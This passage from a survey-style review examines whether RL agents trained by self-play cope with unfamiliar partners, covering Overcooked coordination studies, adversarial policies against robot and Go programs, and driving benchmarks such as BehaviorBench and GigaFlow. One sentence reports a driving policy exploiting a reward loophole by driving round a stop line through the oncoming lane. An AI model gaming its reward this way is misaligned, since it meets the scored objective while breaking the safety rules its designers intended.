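Games allow a cleaner test than traffic because researchers can replace one player and keep everything else the same. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then serve and deliver it for 20 points.

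Carroll and colleagues argued that the success of self-play in games such as Go was a poor guide to tasks like this. In a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent can plan for the best possible opponent, and a human mistake only improves its result. When both players share a score, an agent that expects a perfect partner can do badly as soon as the partner does something else. In their example, an agent picks a branch that would earn 8 points if its partner responded correctly, but the partner doesn't, and the agent gets 1.

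For each of five kitchens, the researchers trained some agents by self-play and others with a model of a human player. They built the model by behaviour cloning, using half of about 16 recorded games between people. They used the other half to build a second human model, which was the test partner. The kitchen and the rules were the same in training and testing, so only the partner changed.

The self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves and much worse with the human model. They struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people. Some of the drop was inevitable because the human model was a weaker cook, but agents trained with that same model scored far higher, so its lack of skill does not explain all of the drop. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually relied on everyone moving in one direction around the ring for a given part of the task. People had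 no such preference, and the agents kept bumping into them until the people gave way. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), which included a later experiment with 25 players, found that the self-play convention suited only half of the situations in that kitchen where the convention made a difference.

Carroll and colleagues also paired their agents with 60 real people. Agents trained with the human model did better than self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The effect was weaker than in simulation, and the researchers guessed that this was because people had learned the agents' habits and worked around them. Drivers might do the same with an automated car, but they would have little chance to learn its habits because most encounters on the road are with strangers and last only a few seconds.

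Another explanation they raised is that the human model behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so its partner practises in a wider range of situations. This might help whether or not the model resembles a person. They thought this explanation unlikely, but proposed training a single self-play agent on arbitrary kitchens to test whether variety alone would be enough.

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents by self-play in randomly generated kitchens and tested them in the five original ones. These agents cooperated better with unfamiliar AI partners than agents that had trained in the test kitchens. With 80 human players in two of the kitchens, they outscored both ordinary self-play agents and agents trained with a population of partners. Agents trained with a partly random partner scored higher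 still, but people preferred playing with the agents from the random kitchens and collided with them less. Varied surroundings improved cooperation with new partners, which counts against a sharp separation between the problems of unexpected behaviour and unfamiliar surroundings.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested new partners and new surroundings separately. In its foraging game, two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with varied goal positions coped well with new positions, but their performance fell when the partner was new. When both were new, they earned about half as much as agents trained with varied positions and varied partners. This game probably exaggerates the problem, because convention may be the only way to settle which goal to choose,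 while in some other tasks the layout suggests an answer. But in Overcooked, 73 people also scored higher with the agents trained on both kinds of variety. Training in varied surroundings helps agents work with new partners, but on this evidence it does not replace training with varied partners.

### Opponents that win by behaving strangely

The partners in Overcooked were ordinary players or models of them. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) instead searched for behaviour that would make a trained policy fail. They froze policies for contests between simulated humanoid robots and used RL to train new opponents against them.

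In one contest, a runner had to get past a blocker. The normal blocker won 47 per cent of the time. The new opponent won 86 per cent of the time while lying on the ground in contorted positions, never standing up. The runner failed to reach the line even though it could easily have gone past. Faulty sensing did not cause the failure, because the runner received the positions of its opponent's joints directly from the simulator. When the researchers hid the opponent's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent of the time.

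In the merge, the situation resembled those in training, but the outcome differed. Here, the opponent's posture gave the network inputs unlike those in training, and the network responded with poor actions. Unexpected behaviour can therefore cause trouble in two ways. The second resembles the problem of unfamiliar weather, except that another agent produced the inputs by moving its body within the normal rules of the game.

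Strange behaviour alone was not enough to win reliably. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of the time in this contest and in sumo wrestling, though they won 30 to 50 per cent of the time in a penalty shoot-out. The most damaging behaviour took 20 million steps of training to find. Drivers who behave oddly are seldom looking for a policy's weak points, so the 86 per cent figure can't be used to estimate how often they would defeat a driving policy. The result does suggest that a policy can do well against ordinary and random opponents and still have serious weaknesses.

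Gleave and colleagues deliberately avoided driving because it is partly cooperative, so even the best possible policy may be exploitable. A driver determined to cause a crash can often do so. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) deals with the same difficulty in the cooking game Overcooked. An opponent rewarded only for a low score simply sabotages the cooking, which reveals nothing about its partner. When the researchers required the opponent to play in a way that could make sense with some partner, it exposed an actual weakness: its partner relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise.

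The robot policies were not especially strong, so more skill might have removed their weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested that possibility on KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The researchers trained opponents that beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games but lost to amateurs. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences, and newly trained opponents defeated them all. One defence put the program through nine rounds of training against successive attackers. A new opponent, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used for the defended program, still won 81 per cent of games against it. Tseng and colleagues ruled out the type of neural network as the cause and named self-play as a likely one.

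### Is it just ordinary distribution shift?

Even if all of this is true, it is still mathematically correct to treat behaviour as one more variable in the contextual Markov decision process, alongside weather and roads. The results of Jha and colleagues give this view some practical support.

The objection is strong when a few known quantities can describe behaviour. If drivers differ only in a cooperation level between 0 and 1, engineers can train a policy across the whole range and test it at the extremes, much as they would with fog density.

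It is less helpful when nobody can list the values. A full description of a driver is a rule for what she does in every situation. With only three possible responses (yield, hold speed or accelerate) and 20 situations, there are $3^{20}$ such rules, or about 3.5 billion. The problem is easier than that count implies, because people follow only a small fraction of these rules and a policy can treat similar drivers alike. But a designer can narrow the list only by knowing which rules people follow.

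*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from the cooking game Overcooked in which training leaves out a whole category of human behaviour. In one kitchen, tomato soup takes many extra moves, so agents trained to maximise the score make only onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may make tomato soup anyway, and an agent trained with the onion cooks then spoils her soup. Its training partners could differ in how they shared the work, but they all made onion soup, so adding more partners of the same kind would not have revealed the omission.

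Nobody can list everything a person might do on the road, but nobody can list every object that might fall off a lorry either, so the lack of a complete list does not by itself set behaviour apart. The difference is that the right response to a person usually depends on what she does next. A car can often handle an unknown object by treating it as an obstacle and stopping or steering round it, because the object will probably stay where it is.

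The sceptic's formalism fits worst where people adapt to the policy, because it draws the context $c$ from a fixed distribution $p(c)$, whatever the policy. Within one encounter, $c$ can include the rule for how a driver reacts. But if pedestrians learn that a certain company's cars always stop, as in Millard-Ball's model, the policy has changed $p(c)$. The Go opponents are an extreme case, since the researchers trained new ones against each defended program. Pedestrians adapt more slowly and less deliberately, but a designer who replaces a policy may have to measure again how people behave around the car, whereas a record of local fog remains valid.

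## Do trained policies fail when the other drivers change?

Researchers test this by freezing a trained policy, changing the traffic around it and counting its failures. If performance falls, the policy may have overfitted, meaning that it relies on habits specific to the drivers it trained with, or the new traffic may be harder for any driver.

### Two early experiments

In his doctoral thesis, *Learning, Evaluating and Optimizing Behavior Policies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Hart (2021) trained policies to leave a lane that was ending and merge into dense traffic moving at about 10 m/s. During training, the simulated drivers aimed to stay 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead. Hart then changed only this headway, cutting it by 20, 40 and 60 per cent, without retraining the policies.

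The 20 per cent cut made little difference to any of Hart's four networks. With a 40 per cent cut, one conventional network lost almost 40 per cent of its success, while networks that represent the cars as a graph, with links between neighbours, lost only a few per cent. The graph networks deteriorated badly when the cut reached 60 per cent. Drivers were then following 0.6 seconds apart, and Hart thought that people would probably crash more often in such traffic too.

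In the traffic they were trained on, the conventional networks completed only about 40 per cent of merges, while the best graph network completed 98 per cent. The comparison therefore does not separate how well a network learned to merge from how well it generalises. The most informative result is that the one competent policy handled a moderate change along a single known dimension.

*Waymax* (2023), which introduced a simulator built on recordings from Waymo's vehicles, used a design that can separate overfitting from harder traffic. The researchers trained one set of policies in IDM traffic and another in log replay, then tested both sets in both kinds of traffic. These are the percentages of test runs with a collision:

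| Training traffic | Tested in IDM traffic | Tested in log replay |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 6.5 | 25.2 |
| Log replay | 4.9 | 8.7 |

Both groups of policies collided more often in log replay than in IDM traffic, as expected, because replayed cars cannot react. The collision rate rose by a factor of 1.8 for the replay-trained policies and 3.9 for the IDM-trained policies, a difference that harder traffic alone doesn't explain. The researchers attribute it to IDM cars stopping for the ego vehicle, so that training among them provides little incentive to learn collision avoidance. This would also explain why the IDM-trained policies did worse than the replay-trained ones even in IDM traffic. The figures are averages over three training runs, but the policies were simple baselines that the researchers expected others to improve on considerably.

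### How BehaviorBench works

In May 2026, Distelzweig and colleagues published BehaviorBench, a set of tests for policies trained by self-play on a much larger scale. The policy under test drives the ego vehicle, and the researchers choose a traffic model to drive the other cars. The starting positions come from recorded traffic scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

The benchmark has 1,000 scenes picked at random and 1,000 picked for interaction. To find the interactive scenes, the researchers scored each recording on features such as how many other road users' paths crossed the ego vehicle's path and how long the ego vehicle spent less than three seconds from a collision. They halved the score if the ego vehicle could reach its destination without turning or changing lanes.

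The eight kinds of traffic include IDM, log replay, SMART (the model that learned to predict movement from recordings) and cars driven by the self-play policy itself. Three more styles, called aggressive, normal and cautious, come from a single network that takes its reward weights as an input, a method called *reward conditioning*. The aggressive drivers have a collision weight of 0.2, against 3.0 for the other two styles, and earn their reward for arriving at any speed up to 30 m/s. The cautious drivers must be below 5 m/s when they arrive. The eighth kind of traffic mixes these three styles.

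Each scene receives a score

$$S = (1-C)(1-O)\,G\,(0.2\,S_{\text{comfort}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{heading}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{centre}}).$$

$C$ is 1 if the ego vehicle causes a collision, $O$ is 1 if it leaves the road, and $G$ is 1 if it reaches its destination. The score is zero if the vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or doesn't reach its destination. Otherwise, the score depends on how smoothly the vehicle drove, how much of the time it pointed along the lane, and how close it stayed to the centreline. The results below are average scores multiplied by 100.

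The ego vehicle is *at fault* if it drives into a stationary car or one ahead of it. If another car hits it from the side or behind, the ego vehicle is at fault only if it was changing lanes. A stationary ego vehicle is never at fault for a collision with another car. These rules matter most in log replay, where the cars behind cannot brake to avoid the ego vehicle.

The researchers trained the self-play policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RL algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. They rewarded it for reaching its destination and penalised it for colliding or leaving the road. For comparison, they tested PDM, a rule-based planner that won a 2023 driving competition. PDM assumes that everyone else will keep the same speed and direction for four seconds. It uses the IDM to generate 15 possible trajectories, each with a different target speed,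 and follows the one that scores best. It cannot change lanes. PDM is a useful control because it does not learn from traffic and so has no training partners to overfit to.

### Near-perfect driving among copies

Training lasted for $10^{11}$ steps, each covering a tenth of a second of one car's driving. This amounts to more than 300 years of simulated driving, and it took about 20 hours on eight graphics processors. Distelzweig and colleagues saved the policy at intervals and tested each version in the interactive scenes.

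Among cars driven by the same policy, the policy had almost no at-fault collisions at any stage of training. In IDM traffic, its at-fault collision rate was about ten times higher and did not improve steadily with training. The gap was wider for a second policy, whose reward also covered comfort and lane-keeping. The researchers concluded that more self-play alone does not teach a policy to drive among other kinds of driver.

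The table below shows the results in the interactive scenes for all eight kinds of traffic. The at-fault columns give the percentage of scenes with an at-fault collision.

| Traffic | Self-play: score | Self-play: at fault | PDM: score | PDM: at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 59.5 | 0.5 | 29.1 | 0.9 |
| Aggressive | 58.4 | 0.9 | 34.0 | 0.6 |
| Normal | 54.1 | 3.4 | 29.6 | 0.7 |
| Mixed | 51.5 | 3.1 | 24.6 | 1.1 |
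| SMART | 48.5 | 4.6 | 30.4 | 1.0 |
| IDM | 46.7 | 4.0 | 24.0 | 1.7 |
| Cautious | 44.3 | 5.9 | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| Log replay | 38.8 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 3.1 |

### Overfitting or harder traffic?

The scores alone are weak evidence of overfitting. The self-play policy scores 22 per cent lower in IDM traffic than in self-play traffic, but PDM, which never trained with either, scores 17 per cent lower. In log replay, the self-play policy's score falls by 35 per cent and PDM's by 29 per cent. Much of the drop must therefore come from traffic that is harder to get through.

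The score also counts unsafe and slow driving together. The self-play policy reached its destination in 80.2 per cent of scenes in IDM traffic, down from 96.9 per cent when the other cars used the same policy. At-fault collisions rose by only 3.5 percentage points, which accounts for about a fifth of the additional failures. In most of the remaining failures, the car presumably ran out of time or was hit by another car.

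The collision rates support the researchers' claim better. The self-play policy caused 5 collisions in 1,000 scenes in self-play traffic and 40 in IDM traffic. PDM's count rose from 9 to 17, an increase small enough to be chance. The comparison is even clearer in SMART traffic, where PDM scored slightly higher than in self-play traffic and had almost the same collision rate. The self-play policy's score fell by 11 points in SMART traffic, and its at-fault collision rate rose from 0.5 to 4.6 per cent.

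However, PDM is an imperfect control. When the other cars were driven by the self-play policy, PDM reached its destination in less than a third of the interactive scenes, partly because it cannot change lanes. A planner that rarely attempts difficult manoeuvres will cause few collisions in any traffic. The self-play policy was far more assertive, which exposed it to drivers who did not make room.

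The random scenes do not show the same contrast. There, the self-play policy's at-fault rate rose from 0.3 per cent among copies of itself to 1.4 per cent in IDM traffic, while PDM's rose from 0.2 to 1.2 per cent. The evidence for overfitting therefore comes mainly from scenes in which drivers have to negotiate.

Distelzweig and colleagues gave no error bars because repeating the training would have required too much computation. Another training run might have produced a policy with different weaknesses. But the gap appeared throughout training and under two different rewards, so it is less likely to be an accident of one run.

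Policies that learn from human recordings can also drive worse in unfamiliar traffic. When SMART drove the ego vehicle in the interactive scenes, it scored best in log replay (37.7) and worse among self-play cars (33.3). The self-play policy showed the reverse pattern. SMART caused a collision in 14.3 per cent of scenes in IDM traffic and 15.3 per cent among cautious drivers, compared with 4.3 per cent when it also drove the other cars. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that SMART has a poor model of how yielding drivers behave.

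### Regular drivers and recorded ones

IDM drivers are among the most predictable a policy could meet, yet the self-play policy still collided with them, so unfamiliar behaviour can cause collisions without being erratic. A plausible reason is that the policy's training partners would move aside or brake when it pushed in, while an IDM car reacts only to a vehicle directly ahead. These collisions are little evidence of how the policy would cope with a drunk driver or a child running into the road.

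The results for the three driving styles are also counterintuitive. Aggressive drivers hardly affected the self-play policy, but it scored lower among cautious drivers than in any other traffic that could react. The aggressive drivers' reward weights are the closest to the policy's own, so these drivers may have been the most familiar. But PDM also did much better among aggressive drivers than among cautious ones, and familiarity can't explain that. The simulator removes each car once it reaches its destination, so slow drivers may block the road by staying on it longer than fast ones.

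In log replay, the other cars repeat recorded human driving and cannot react to the policy. The 21.2 per cent at-fault rate therefore does not estimate how often the policy would hit real drivers, many of whom would have braked or moved over. The rate is still somewhat informative, because the fault rules exclude most collisions in which a replayed car hits the ego vehicle from behind.

In nuPlan, a widely used benchmark built on recorded driving in four cities, pedestrians and cyclists only repeat their recorded movements, as they do in BehaviorBench. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), nuPlan's designers did not make them react because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". These benchmarks therefore do not test how policies handle the reactions of pedestrians and cyclists, the road users whose behaviour is hardest to predict.

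Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, found 51 scenes in nuPlan's standard test in which PDM scored below 60 per cent. In 20, the simulation was at fault, for example because the ego vehicle began off the road or an object suddenly appeared in front of it. In another eight, IDM cars behaved unrealistically, for instance by running a red light. In 13, PDM made basic errors, such as getting stuck at a stop line.

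Of the remaining ten scenes, six ended in collisions with replayed pedestrians, who could not react, and four in collisions at merges, where IDM cars ignored the ego vehicle because it was still in the neighbouring lane. Counting failures in such a test without examining them would be a poor way to measure how PDM copes with people.

The traffic model can also affect which planner looks best. Peng and colleagues replaced IDM traffic with their learned traffic model in a set of difficult nuPlan scenes. The score of a planner trained on recorded driving rose from 68.8 to 75.7, while that of a planner that itself uses IDM fell from 62.3 to 57.5. The learned planner's lead therefore grew from 7 points to 18. Benchmark designers who want to know how a policy would do among people need to justify their choice of traffic as carefully as their choice of roads.

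### Adding rules to the self-play policy

Distelzweig and colleagues also combined PDM with the self-play policy. PDM drives unless all 15 of its trajectories would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, in which case the self-play policy takes over. The combined planner then simulates the policy's eight most probable actions for one second each and chooses the one with the best result.

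In the interactive scenes, this hybrid scored higher than the self-play policy in seven of the eight kinds of traffic and almost the same in self-play traffic. In the random scenes, it had the highest score in all eight. The relative improvement in safety was largest in IDM traffic, where at-fault collisions in interactive scenes fell from 4.0 to 0.5 per cent. They fell from 5.9 to 1.7 per cent among cautious drivers and from 4.6 to 2.9 per cent in SMART traffic.

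The hybrid was safer partly because it attempted less. In interactive IDM traffic, it reached its destination in 66.7 per cent of scenes, compared with 80.2 per cent for the self-play policy alone. It still scored higher because it drove more smoothly and kept to its lane better. When it drove among the reward-conditioned drivers, it left the road in 2 to 3 per cent of scenes, more often than the self-play policy did.

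The hybrid's performance still depended on how the other cars drove. It scored 59.4 among self-play cars, 48.5 in IDM traffic and 41.7 in log replay, where it still caused a collision in 14.6 per cent of scenes. Its forecasts also assume that other cars will carry on as they are, whatever the ego vehicle does. Its scores in interactive scenes gradually declined when the researchers had it simulate the policy's actions more than one second ahead. They think this assumption makes the planner too cautious over longer periods, because it cannot predict that another driver might make room.

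### Results on older benchmarks

On nuPlan's standard test with IDM traffic, the self-play policy scored 67.2, PDM 92.1 and the hybrid 92.5. The researchers had trained this version of the policy on nuPlan's own maps, so unfamiliar roads don't obviously explain its low score. Collisions alone don't obviously explain it either, since the policy scored 91.5 out of 100 for avoiding them, against PDM's 97.9, but only 39.2 for comfort, against PDM's 94.7.

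*CaRL* (2025) shows on the same test that RL policies do not always lose performance when the traffic changes. Its RL policy scored 91.3 in log replay and 90.6 in IDM traffic, the best result of any learned planner in the comparison. Planners trained by imitation had more trouble moving from replay to IDM. But PDM scored 92 without ever changing lanes, which shows that the test demands little negotiation. A policy that rarely needs other drivers to make room can do well in both kinds of traffic.

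Hallgarten and colleagues made a harder test, interPlan, by adding obstacles, people and new destinations to 80 nuPlan scenes. Some IDM cars brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, while more assertive ones wait until it has merged completely. Pedestrians step out near places such as bus stops when the ego vehicle approaches, but they always leave it a chance to react.

PDM's score dropped from 92 on the standard test to 42 on interPlan. GameFormer, a planner trained on nuPlan's recordings, dropped from 75 to 11. Other people's behaviour was not the main reason. PDM scored 18 at construction zones and zero at accident sites, both of which required it to get round an obstacle. It scored 48 with jaywalkers, although there were only ten such scenes. Because interPlan changes both the task and other people's behaviour, its overall score cannot separate their effects.

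When Distelzweig and colleagues ran their own planners on interPlan, the self-play policy scored 42.1, PDM 41.7 and the hybrid 43.2. One scene can change the average by up to 1.25 points, so these differences are too small to rank the planners. The self-play policy still caught up with PDM after trailing it by 25 points on the standard test.

### Breaking rules and misjudging others

A benchmark score is not enough to determine why a policy failed. Sisask and colleagues examined individual failures in an August 2026 study. They trained policies by self-play, with varied reward weights, on a map of Tartu in Estonia, then tested them in CARLA, a simulator with synthetic towns, and in Waymax with IDM traffic.

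Many of the failures in CARLA were traffic-rule violations, which can happen without any change in the other drivers. In 62 per cent of the 117 stop-sign violations the researchers watched, there was no other car the policy needed to respond to. In another 24 per cent, the policy stopped to give way, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The researchers also inspected 110 red-light violations and estimated that 84 per cent came from a mismatch in scoring, because CARLA penalised cars that had already crossed the line when the light changed. In the rest, the policy exploited a loophole in its reward by driving round the stop line through the oncoming lane.

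Other failures did involve misjudging what another driver would do. In CARLA, the policy sometimes pulled out to pass a car while another was coming towards it. Both cars braked in time, but then stayed where they were because neither gave way. Sisask and colleagues concluded that their policies relied too heavily on cooperation from other vehicles. If copies of the policy had been driving both cars, one would presumably have given way.

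The researchers examined 56 failures in Waymax. In 14 per cent, a car ahead or to the side braked and the ego vehicle hit it. In 11 per cent, the ego vehicle moved into another car's lane and that car ran into it. In nearly a third, the ego vehicle hit the edge of the road because of a steering or position error, and in a fifth, another car had appeared in front of or inside the ego vehicle. The first two groups, a quarter of the failures, clearly involved misjudging a moving car. The better of the two policies collided in 2.2 per cent of Waymax scenes, compared with 0.43 per cent for GigaFlow, a larger self-play system, so self-play does not have to lead to poor results in IDM traffic.

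A policy can avoid collisions and still learn the wrong convention for who gives way. Sisask and colleagues tested a policy in 63 junction scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The policy drove both cars without any collisions, but in 59 per cent of the scenes the main-road car gave way to the side-road car. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its choice of who went first changed in only one scene. Human drivers on a main road normally expect the side-road car to wait. Because the same policy drove both cars, the test cannot show what would happen if a human driver on the main road refused to give way.

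## Does training in more varied or more human-like traffic help?

A policy trained only among copies of itself learns habits that suit those copies. Researchers have tried two main remedies. One makes the copies drive differently from one another, so that no single habit works with all of them. The other makes the copies drive more like people. Both have reduced failures in simulation, but they prepare a policy for different things.

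### One network, many driving styles

Reward conditioning trains one network to drive in a range of styles, so an engineer who wants varied traffic doesn't need a separate training run for each style. At the start of an episode, the simulator draws a set of reward weights for each car. The network receives those weights as an input, alongside positions and speeds, and the simulator uses them to calculate the car's reward. With a low collision weight, a car gets more reward by squeezing through gaps than by waiting, and a high weight reverses this. Because the weights are part of its input, the network can learn both ways of driving instead of a compromise. After training, an engineer can choose a style by setting the weights.

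Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues used a driver-type parameter in early work on merging, *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (2019). Lee, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Driving Policy Learning with Guided Meta Reinforcement Learning*, describe each driver's attitude to the ego vehicle with a single number. Their ego vehicle has to turn left at a T-junction that has no signs or lights. Every other driver $i$ has a preference $\beta_i$ and receives the reward

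$$R_i = r_i + \beta_i\, r_0 .$$

Here $r_i$ is the driver's own reward for moving quickly, arriving and not crashing, and $r_0$ is the ego vehicle's reward for the same things. A driver with a positive $\beta$ gains when the ego vehicle gets through, so it has a reason to yield, while a driver with a negative $\beta$ gains by blocking it. The ego vehicle cannot observe $\beta$.

The formula also shows where aggression becomes hostility. If the two cars collide, both receive the same negative reward $r_{\text{fail}}$, so the driver's total is $(1+\beta)\,r_{\text{fail}}$. At $\beta = -1$ the driver receives no penalty for the collision, and below −1 the driver receives a positive reward for it. Lee and colleagues trained their drivers with values of $\beta$ from −1 to 3.

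Drawing $\beta$ at random from this range did not produce sensible aggressive drivers. The researchers therefore first trained five guiding policies, one for each whole number from −1 to 3. They then trained the main network on the full range, and penalised it for departing from a guiding policy whenever $\beta$ was within 0.1 of that policy's value. This applied to about a fifth of the drivers. (The "meta" in the title refers to one policy that covers many preferences. The network does not adapt to new experience, as it would in meta-learning.)

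The researchers then trained the ego vehicle in traffic that was half IDM and half guided drivers, and tested it among drivers trained with a different RL algorithm, some with $\beta$ as low as −3. An ego policy trained only in IDM traffic did well among IDM cars but often collided with the learned drivers. The policy trained in mixed traffic handled these unfamiliar drivers better.

Lee and colleagues also trained an ego policy among drivers from a network that had no guiding policies. It did well in its training traffic but poorly in unfamiliar traffic, so random weights are not enough if the network has not learned to act on them. The test was still narrow because it used a single junction, where cars followed fixed paths and chose among three target speeds. The unfamiliar drivers also pursued the same kind of reward as the familiar ones, sometimes with a more extreme $\beta$.

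### GigaFlow

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, applied reward conditioning on a far larger scale at Apple. Their simulator, GigaFlow, runs 38,400 worlds at once with up to 150 road users in each, all controlled by one network. The reward has nine terms, including penalties for collisions, leaving the road, discomfort and crossing a red light. The weights on these terms are random, so some agents take more risks than others, some tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic.

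Each agent has access to its own weights and destination but not anyone else's. The network also has no memory, so it cannot use what another driver did five seconds ago to infer what that driver is like. It has to find actions that work reasonably well with any driver it might face.

The researchers also varied many other things. Road users range from 0.8 to 7 metres in length and respond differently to throttle and steering. Traffic lights change at random intervals, and in a fifth of episodes none of them work. The eight maps appear in 128 stretched, skewed and mirrored versions.

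A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run costs under $8,000. Most of this driving is uneventful, so the algorithm estimates how much better or worse each action was than expected, and drops every step where the difference is less than 1 per cent of a running estimate of the largest difference. This removed about 80 per cent of the samples and more than doubled the training speed. It also partly addresses Liu and Feng's point about rarity, since nobody has to label the informative samples by hand, but the algorithm can only choose among events that the simulated traffic produces.

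Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without any training on those benchmarks. It outperformed the best earlier planners on all three, including some designed or trained for a single benchmark. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers reviewed each one and attributed 56 per cent to unavoidable actions by IDM cars, such as swerving into the ego vehicle, and 42 per cent to scenes that began with a collision already in progress. They judged that the policy could have avoided only five. In nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four from pedestrians who could not react, and two from other cars running red lights.

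These results are impressive for a policy that never saw human driving, but they are weaker evidence about unexpected behaviour than they might seem. Although the paper describes the tests as taking place among human drivers, human data in nuPlan and Waymax mainly supplied the starting positions and, in Waymax, the paths, while versions of the IDM set the other cars' speeds. The researchers also excused some of the failures most relevant here when they reviewed collisions. In CARLA, a fifth of the recorded infractions involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and did not react to the car. The researchers argued that a policy could avoid these only by overfitting drastically to that scenario. They may be right that the collisions were unavoidable, but in that case the benchmark cannot show that the policy copes with people who dart into the road.

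Some direct evidence comes from scripted tests that changed only whether one nearby car behaved predictably or unpredictably. The policy changed lanes to avoid a car that cut in, and it overtook one that stopped in the road without warning. The paper presents these as examples and gives no failure rate.

The headline figure of 17.5 years of driving between incidents, or more than 3 million kilometres, comes from self-play. For that test, the researchers reduced the random disturbances and gave every car weights that put safety first. For reference, they mention that Americans drive about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the simulated cars shared the road with careful copies of themselves rather than with human drivers.

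It is also hard to tell how much of GigaFlow's success comes from variety. The self-play policy in BehaviorBench, whose copies shared one reward, had more trouble in IDM traffic, but it was trained for only a tenth as many steps. GigaFlow combines reward conditioning with long training, noise and randomised maps, and its benchmark scores don't show how much each contributes.

### Different weights, similar drivers

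Sisask and colleagues, who tried to reproduce the GigaFlow approach on their map of Tartu, checked whether cars with different weights drove differently, and found that in some respects they did. Nearly half of all collisions involved a car with a collision weight below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, although fewer than a fifth of randomly chosen pairs would include such a car. The other car's weight made little difference. The researchers suggest that avoiding a collision depends on both drivers, and that one driver has a limited ability to prevent it alone. If so, even an excellent ego policy will have some collisions in traffic with reckless drivers.

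Varying the penalty for leaving the road produced much less variety. Cars with very low weights left the road more often, but across the top three-quarters of the range, above 0.25, the weight had no visible effect. A designer who reports only the range of weights may therefore overstate how varied the traffic was.

Variety did not make the Tartu policies robust either. On three sets of CARLA routes, the two policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100, while GigaFlow scored between 92 and 99. Much of the gap came from breaking traffic rules and not finishing routes, since one of the policies hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GigaFlow but still scored no higher than 29. Both Tartu networks were also about a tenth of the size of GigaFlow's, and they trained on 57 and 630 years of driving.

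Another limit is that GigaFlow treats a pedestrian as a very small vehicle that obeys the same equations of motion as a car. By those equations, a pedestrian modelled as 0.8 metres long has a turning radius of about 0.8 metres and needs almost a second to turn its simulated wheels fully. It cannot step sideways, and the simulator draws its top speed from the same range as a lorry's. A policy trained among such pedestrians gets no practice with someone who jumps back onto the kerb.

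In the Tartu simulator, pedestrians crossed the road on fixed trajectories and never reacted to a car. Sisask and colleagues tested a policy trained there in 64 scenes with a pedestrian on a crossing. In 71 per cent of the scenes, the car let the pedestrian go first by driving over the crossing behind them. This is safe when pedestrians never hesitate or turn back, which may be why the policy learned it. With a real pedestrian, its safety depends on the person continuing at the same pace.

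*SHRED* (October 2026) gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians separate equations of motion, rewards and ways of choosing destinations. All three learn together by self-play, without recordings of human movement. The simulated pedestrians therefore no longer behave like cars, but they will hesitate only if some part of the reward or the simulation gives them a reason to.

Letting the traffic learn does not always improve the ego policy. *DriveZero* compared two versions of its policy in a simulator that also contained IDM cars. In one, the policy controlled only the ego vehicle, and in the other it also drove up to ten more cars. Four variants of the self-play version averaged between 92.2 and 93.1 over six tests. These scores were comparable to the single-car version's, with no consistent advantage, despite twice as many training updates. Scores this high may have left little room for a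 benefit to appear.

### Pulling self-play towards human driving

Training with varied rewards can produce simulated drivers that differ from one another but don't drive like people. GigaFlow's designers addressed this by tuning nine reward terms. In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues proposed using a small amount of human driving data instead. Their reward consists only of +1 for arriving and −1 for colliding or leaving the road.

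Their method has two stages. First, they train an imitation policy, the *anchor*, by behaviour cloning on a short sample of recorded driving, and freeze it. Then they train a new policy from scratch by self-play and add a penalty for driving differently from the anchor. If $\tau(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the anchor takes action $a$ after observation $o$, and $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the policy's, the penalty is

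$$\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi) = \lambda \sum_a \tau(a \mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)} .$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also appears in the definition of Bayesian surprise. $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for departing from the anchor. Suppose the anchor would yield at a junction with probability 0.9 and otherwise go. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is zero for a policy with the same probabilities, 0.37 for one that yields half the time, and 1.76 for one that yields a tenth of the time. The policy can still depart from the anchor where the gain in reward exceeds the penalty, and the finished policies drove much better than their anchors.

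The training algorithm calculates the penalty in situations the policy reaches in self-play, so the policy gets guidance even in situations that no recording covers. The guidance is least reliable there, though, because an imitation policy has little basis for its choices in situations unlike its training examples.

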